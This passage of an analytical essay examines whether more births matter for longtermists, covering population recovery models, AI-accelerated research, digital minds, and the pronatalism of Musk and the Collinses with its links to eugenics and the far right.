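In the previous section's comparison, a baby boom beat a small reduction in extinction risk only if the boom's effect on population size lasted. According to the 2022 forum assessment, that effect will probably fade. Digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) may replace biological reproduction as the main way of adding people, and the assessment puts the chance of this becoming possible within a thousand years at better than even. If it doesn't happen, fertility might recover anyway, or the population might grow until it reached the limit of available resources, which extra births now would not raise.

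The assessment describes one exception. A future generation might fix the population at whatever size suited the people alive at the time. If the population was larger at that point, it could then stay larger permanently.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, give reasons to think population changes could last much longer. They ask whether the population would recover after a disaster that killed many people but not everyone. Longtermists who put extinction first often assume that it would. Whether it does depends on why people have children:

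- If couples follow social norms about family size, a population cut in half stays half as large as it would have been.
- If land and other natural resources limit the population, survivors have more to share. They have more children until the population recovers. This is the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, survivors earn higher wages. They can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, but larger losses grow worse over time.

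The Malthusian model fits modern history badly, since people in rich countries have had fewer children as they became wealthier. It might fit the distant future better if evolution favours high fertility or machines multiply until they run short of energy.

Alexandrie and Eden also estimate the value of a permanent increase in population. Suppose a donor saves a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and invests another $40,000 to keep capital per person unchanged. In the Barro-Becker model, the population then stays larger indefinitely. If the future contains 10²⁴ lives, each $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity spending. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, because cloning or mind uploading could completely change how people reproduce.

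### Who inherits a shrinking world?

The economist Robin Hanson worries about what happens before any recovery. He argues that cultures used to compete, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Today most of the world shares one broad culture, which faces little competition and can drift into customs that undermine it. He sees low fertility as the main example. He expects innovation to slow to a halt as the population falls, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to eventually become dominant.

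Exponential growth makes this more plausible than it sounds. North America has roughly 400,000 Amish. If their population doubled every 20 years, it would exceed 800 million in 220 years.

Geruso and Spears support their reply that fertility is falling in such groups too with data from India. They divided the population into 16 groups by education, region and religion, and found that the average number of children women had by age 30 was falling in every one. They also cite research finding that, in low-fertility populations, differences between high- and low-fertility families raise the overall fertility rate by only about 4%. In another set of simulations, a very fertile minority took around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

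One reply to Geruso and Spears in an online discussion is that if the fertility of the Amish falls, another group could take their place. Only one group has to maintain a high birth rate and retain its children as members. The forum assessment's prediction of a recovery relies on this possibility. Such a recovery would be good news for anyone worried about extinction, but perhaps not for someone who values science and liberal institutions, if the successful group rejects them. Hanson's scenario is also a reason to doubt that low fertility alone would end humanity, since in it some group survives and becomes dominant.

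### AI as a replacement for researchers

Jones ends his presentation by asking whether AI could produce ideas, "so people are not necessary". By late 2026, AI was already doing part of the work of producing ideas. In November, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much research was speeding up at a leading AI company.

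If the population shrinks by 1% a year, total research stays constant if each person, with AI's help, does 1% more every year. A one-time doubling of research per person would make up for about 70 years of decline. But a speed-up at an AI company might not carry over to research in general. AI companies work on software, where experiments are quick and progress is easy to measure. Researchers running a drug trial still have to wait to see whether patients get better or worse.

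The effect is also hard to measure. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for relying on a small survey about how people used its models, partly because people give unreliable answers to such questions. METR also said that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

Even so, the timing now counts against the argument for births. Geruso and Spears warned in their chapter that "depopulation could win the race" against technology. But the earliest peak in world population that economists now project is around 2056, and AI is already speeding up some research three decades before that. A child born in 2027 will not be ready to do research until about 2050, so they also cannot help with any danger from AI that arrives sooner.

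People would still matter for progress if AI stopped improving, or if some steps in research still needed them, because those steps would limit the whole process. Both possibilities are reasons for some concern about depopulation, but they support a much weaker claim than Jones's original assumption that all ideas come from people.

In Kuruc's model, a larger population doesn't increase the total number of lives if a dangerous invention ends humanity, because more people bring the invention forward. If AI does the research, the date of the invention no longer depends on population size, so a larger population means more lives before the end, as in the asteroid case. AI therefore weakens the argument that more births are needed for progress, but it can give someone who holds the total view a stronger reason to favor births, because they add to the number of lives.

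### Digital minds as additional people

Whether an AI system can do research is a separate question from whether it is conscious. If digital minds can have good lives, they matter on the total view for the same reason that children do, and copying one might cost far less than raising a child.

This possibility changes Alexandrie and Eden's calculation, which uses 10²⁴ future lives, 20 million times as many as in MacAskill's picture of a long future on Earth. That many lives would probably require space settlement, digital minds or both, and in such a future today's family sizes would have little influence on the population. If the permanent increase applied only to MacAskill's future on Earth, $100 would add about 14,000 lives instead of 275 billion. Preventing extinction would still protect the larger future.

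The forum assessment makes a similar point using probabilities. Even a 10% chance of a vast digital population could outweigh everything that happens in futures without one, so longtermists should concentrate on the futures where births matter least. The argument depends on letting unlikely but enormous outcomes dominate the decision, which MacAskill now wants to avoid.

The argument also assumes that digital minds would be conscious, and AI's success at research does not show that they would be. If they have no experiences, they add no wellbeing, however many there are, and the number of biological people matters again. On a person-affecting view, creating extra digital minds is neutral, just as extra births are, although how digital minds fare once they exist would still matter.

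## Does the pronatalism of Musk and the Collinses come from longtermism, and is it eugenic?

Elon Musk and the activists Malcolm and Simone Collins have done more than any philosopher to make falling birth rates a public issue. They share some premises with longtermists, but they also worry about particular cultures, nations and kinds of people. The longtermist case for more births doesn't depend on those concerns.

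### What Musk is afraid of losing

Musk's concern is older than the word "longtermism". *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back* (Marx, 2023) quotes him from a 2015 biography: "if each successive generation of smart people has fewer kids, that's probably bad." Marx adds that Musk did not say anyone else should have fewer children. The term dates from 2017, according to the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, although people were working on existential risk before then.

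By 2021 Musk was saying that civilization would "crumble" if people did not have more children. In 2022 he recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* as "a close match for my philosophy", but didn't explain which parts matched. That year he also argued that if there weren't enough people for Earth, there wouldn't be enough for Mars. That is close to a longtermist argument, because he wants a Mars colony as insurance against a disaster on Earth.

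Musk's statements in 2026 are mostly about countries and cultures. In August, after Singapore announced S$70,000 of support for each child, he wrote "Humans are disappearing", as AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026) reports. The same month he said that deaths exceeded births in 21 of the European Union's 27 countries and that they were heading for extinction, according to the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). In October he said that many cultures were dying out, according to the news site Infox.ru (2026).

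"Extinction" is right about the direction of population change but misleading about its speed. Germany's fertility rate was 1.32 in 2025. If it stayed there for ten generations, or about three centuries, and nobody immigrated, the population would fall to about 1.3 million, or 1.6% of today's.

Musk's forecasts about technology weaken the economic reasons for his alarm about low birth rates. In 2024 he predicted that humanoid robots would outnumber people by 2040, and in 2025 he said that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. If Musk is right about robots, they will outnumber people before a child born in 2026 grows up, and that child will not be needed to staff a factory or pay for anyone's pension. He could still want more births because he values human survival, or particular cultures, for their own sake.

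### The gift to the University of Texas

The Musk Foundation gave the University of Texas at Austin $10 million in 2021. The foundation's tax filings listed its purpose only as "research programs", but Bloomberg used interviews and academic documents to connect the money to the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative, according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk's concerns over declining fertility*. The university would not comment, citing donor privacy laws. Benzinga reports that Musk replied "I care very much" when someone on Twitter praised the gift. The gift is certain, and its purpose is well supported but not officially confirmed.

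Dean Spears, who co-wrote *After the Spike*, leads the initiative. Readers of his work should know about the gift from Musk's foundation, though they can check his population projections against public UN data. The gift is also weak evidence of where Musk got his views, since he was already worried about birth rates when his foundation made it.

### The Collinses' case

Malcolm and Simone Collins are former tech workers and venture capitalists who founded the advocacy group Pronatalist.org. In *Demographic Collapse* (2022), they tried to persuade effective altruists to treat falling birth rates as a cause area.

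The Collinses' best-known statistic is that at 0.7 births per woman, every 100 South Koreans will have 4.3 great-grandchildren. The arithmetic is correct, since each generation would be 35% as large as the one before, and 100 people would have 35 children, 12.25 grandchildren and about 4.3 great-grandchildren. The Collinses admit that assuming a constant birth rate is a simplification. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024, which would give 5.3 great-grandchildren.

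They expect shrinking cities to go bankrupt. Suppose a city spends half its budget on debts and pensions. If its tax revenue falls by 30%, those costs stay the same, so the money left for everything else falls by 60%. They use Detroit as an example, but acknowledge that it shrank because its industry collapsed and people left, not because of low birth rates.

They also fear a "cultural mass extinction". They list groups with very low birth rates, including Koreans, Italians, Jains and Parsis, and argue that a world with fewer cultures would have fewer ways of solving problems. They expect the groups that keep growing to be more tribal, hierarchical and dogmatic, and they expect effective altruism to disappear because its members have few children. They think this partly because they believe genes influence political views, and they cite twin studies that put the heritability of those views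 at about 40%.

The Collinses think government policy and fertility treatment have a low chance of raising birth rates, while artificial wombs and new family cultures have a high one. They want families to build cultures that keep birth rates high for many generations. They say that if one family had eight children in every generation for eleven generations, its descendants would outnumber everyone alive today.

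Eight to the eleventh power is about 8.6 billion, so this is also correct, but only if every descendant marries an outsider. If descendants married one another, the eleventh generation would have about 8.4 million people. Every descendant also has to keep the custom. The Collinses cite Scott Alexander's estimate that 80% of children leave Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have very large families. If 80% left in each generation, only about 180 people in the eleventh would still be following the plan. The Collinses reply that the children who leave take their genes with them, so each generation will be more loyal than the last.

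### How effective altruists responded

One commenter noted that the post had a score of minus 38 at the time. Another objected to its "genetic determinism" and said that caring about whether the right people have children conflicts with giving everyone's interests equal weight. The Collinses answered that they wanted to preserve many ethnicities and cultures, and that they feared a future with less support for gay rights. Other readers thought AI would make the problem irrelevant, and the post calls AI the biggest "wild card".

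But the movement was not uniformly hostile. A commenter noted that Pronatalist.org had received $482,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Fortune (2024) describes a donation of just under half a million dollars from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on existential risk. This is probably the same money, since Tallinn is the fund's main donor. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a major source of money for effective altruism, Simone Collins told a journalist that her "pronatalist, long-termist-civilization-building-focused" faction was now much more likely to become dominant. The Collinses thus claimed the longtermist label, and at least one important longtermist donor supported them, but most of the readers they tried to recruit rejected their case.

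### Pronatalism in American politics

The political right received the Collinses more warmly. In late 2023 they spoke at the first Natal Conference, or NatalCon, in Austin, Texas. *Breed or Die*, an investigation by HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right, reports that the conference's organizer, Kevin Dolan, was an activist in a far-right Mormon movement. The white nationalist Jared Taylor attended as a guest. Malcolm Collins said he had not known that Taylor would be there, and that racists won't change their minds unless they hear other ideas. A second NatalCon took place in Austin in March 2025.

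By then pronatalists had allies in the White House. Donald Trump had promised a "baby boom" during his 2024 campaign. JD Vance told an anti-abortion rally in January 2025, days after becoming vice president, that he wanted "more babies in the United States of America". That same month the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told his department to give preference to communities with above-average marriage and birth rates when awarding funds. This rewards places where people already have more children, but it gives people little reason to have another, since one more baby will hardly change a community's chance of getting funding.

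In 2025, Congress raised the maximum child tax credit from $2,000 to $2,200 and promised a $1,000 investment account to each American citizen born from 2025 through 2028. Contributions could begin in July 2026. At about 3.6 million births a year, the deposits cost roughly $3.6 billion annually. By the spending estimate cited earlier, they would add about 0.003 children per woman.

The members of this coalition disagree about more than money. Trump has promoted in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors create embryos in a laboratory, and the Collinses want parents to be able to screen those embryos for desirable traits. Catholic teaching rejects IVF. Nationalists often want births as a substitute for immigration. HOPE not hate quotes a slogan from the German party AfD, "Larger Families instead of Mass Immigration", and an article in the magazine *Aporia* that proposed ending academic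 scholarships for women so that they would have more children.

### Does it matter whose children they are?

One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask whether more births elsewhere would solve the problem. On the total view they would, because a happy child in Nigeria adds as much wellbeing as an equally happy child in Germany. They would not satisfy the AfD. Nor would they satisfy the Collinses, because more Nigerians would not save Korean or Parsi culture. More births elsewhere would address Musk's warning about humanity, but not his warning about dying cultures.

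Longtermists sometimes care who has the children, though. The total view values equally happy lives equally, but people also differ in how their actions affect the future. A commenter on the Collinses' post quoted the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his 2013 thesis that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more innovation. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested that cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities, or engineering people to be better researchers, could make up for a smaller population, although he expected laws and social norms to be obstacles.

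Anyone who wants more births because people produce ideas will be tempted to prefer the births of likely inventors. That preference doesn't necessarily follow, because educating children in poor countries would also produce more inventors. But the temptation comes from longtermist reasoning itself, and believing that all lives have equal value doesn't remove it.

The Collinses' argument about culture also resembles longtermism. If the groups that have the most children today will determine the values of the future, a longtermist should care which groups those are. The weak point is their claim about genes, because the 40% figure describes differences among the individuals in a study and can't be used to predict how quickly a whole population's values will change. In the comments, the Collinses cite research by Vogl and Freese, who found that the larger size of conservative families added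 about 8 million American adults to the opponents of same-sex marriage by 2018. The effect is substantial, but opposition still fell because so many people changed their minds.

### The undercover investigation

HOPE not hate sent an undercover reporter to meet the Collinses in 2023. Malcolm Collins told the reporter that although they tell journalists their campaign is for everyone, "in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He later said he meant their marketing, because ideas spread downward from influential people. That does not fit well with another of his remarks about the same elites, that "they are also the people we want having kids".

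The Collinses also believe that intelligence is declining because less intelligent people have more children. Malcolm Collins cited a study which found that the average IQ of American university students had fallen by 0.2 points a year since the mid-twentieth century. HOPE not hate checked the study, whose researchers attributed the fall to the growth in university attendance, from about 10% of young people around 1940 to about 60% now.

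This explanation could account for the whole decline. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If universities had admitted exactly the top 10% of scorers in 1940, their students would have averaged about 126. If they admitted exactly the top 60% today, the average would be about 110. The average would have fallen by 16 or 17 points, or 0.2 a year, with no change in the population's intelligence. Real universities do not select so precisely, but the example shows why the study is not evidence of genetic decline.

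Some of the report's other evidence is weaker. It compares a neo-Nazi magazine's headline from 1983 with a similar one in *The Times* in 2001, but two editors can choose similar wording without sharing an ideology. It is more revealing that the Collinses recommended a book by Edward Dutton that makes racist claims about Black children, though they said they regretted the recommendation when HOPE not hate showed them the passage. Malcolm Collins also said that a fear of being "replaced" by other groups is a strong motivation to have children.

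Whether this is eugenics depends partly on the definition. Malcolm Collins defines eugenics as a state or social group trying to force genetic choices on a whole population, which he and his wife oppose. Historians also use the word for voluntary efforts to increase the share of people with supposedly desirable traits, which they call positive eugenics. Malcolm Collins told the reporter that IQ was the top priority when he and his wife selected embryos. Together, that priority and his remark about which people should have children fit the broader definition, although wanting all parents to have more children does not.

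### Torres and Gebru's case against longtermism

Torres, a former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a wider accusation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically improve human abilities. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists also hope for posthuman minds, superintelligent AI and space settlement. Rationalists study how to think more clearly.

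Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the paper in which Gebru and Torres set out their argument. The parts that concern population are:

1. **Ancestry.** Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which shaped the other movements. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle.
2. **Who reproduces.** Early eugenicists tried to control which people had children. Gebru and Torres say that the same prejudices survive in today's emphasis on IQ and in support for the writer Charles Murray, whom they accuse of scientific racism.
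3. **Utopia.** People who expect a paradise with trillions of inhabitants can use it to excuse harm to people alive now.

The history is largely right. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a view's origins alone can't show what it implies. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and calculating a correlation isn't eugenic. Bad origins are a good reason to look for inherited prejudices, but the evidence for them has to come from what people believe and do now.

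Critics often find eugenic ideas in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning genetic changes that make a population worse, among the ways civilization might permanently stagnate. Bostrom wrote that advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. He suggested that if this continued for a long time, humanity might become more fertile but less intelligent.

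He then gave reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen sharply over the past century, though it was unclear whether this meant real gains in intelligence. Parents might soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health. He also thought human evolution was far too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the question irrelevant. The passage shows that a founder of the field took a eugenic worry seriously enough to list it, but it doesn't support a campaign for more births among the intelligent. His hopes for genetic choice could still be called eugenic, since Torres regards voluntary enhancement as a newer, "liberal" form of eugenics.

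Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that the acronym lumps together people who share some premises but not conclusions. Torres and Gebru group the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if it is delayed. Many effective altruists who worry about AI are not transhumanists. The same objection applies to pronatalism. MacAskill and Musk both want a large future population, but MacAskill puts career choice well ahead of having children, while Musk has called population collapse a bigger danger than global warming.

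Brennan also denies that longtermists act on the idea that paradise justifies anything. Philosophers invent disturbing thought experiments to test their principles, and most never act on them. Large effective altruist funders still spend money on people alive today. But Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that this creates the danger. The earlier worry about coercion is one example of that danger.

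### More babies, or no humans at all?

Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, also accuses many technology leaders, including Musk, of wanting digital beings to replace humanity and regarding this as progress. This seems at first to conflict with the charge that the same circles are obsessed with having babies.

In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig, Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species disappears permanently, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors, such as genetically modified humanoids or superintelligent AIs. Someone could campaign against final extinction while accepting terminal extinction, and might want talented humans to have children now so that somebody can build the successors later. Torres sees both as part of a wish to produce superior beings, first by breeding better humans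 and then by creating something better than humans.

This explains how one person could hold both views, but it doesn't show that the same people do. The Collinses want particular human cultures to last for many generations, which would be impossible if digital beings replaced everyone. Musk's view is less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that it was increasingly likely they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He seems to have feared this outcome rather than planned for it, although he has since founded his own AI company.

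Longtermists also disagree about whether it would be acceptable for digital minds to replace humanity. On the total view, happy digital minds could make up for the loss. A longtermist can reject replacement if they think that humanity has special value, or that nobody may sacrifice existing people for the sake of new ones. Neither position determines how many children people should have before any such replacement.
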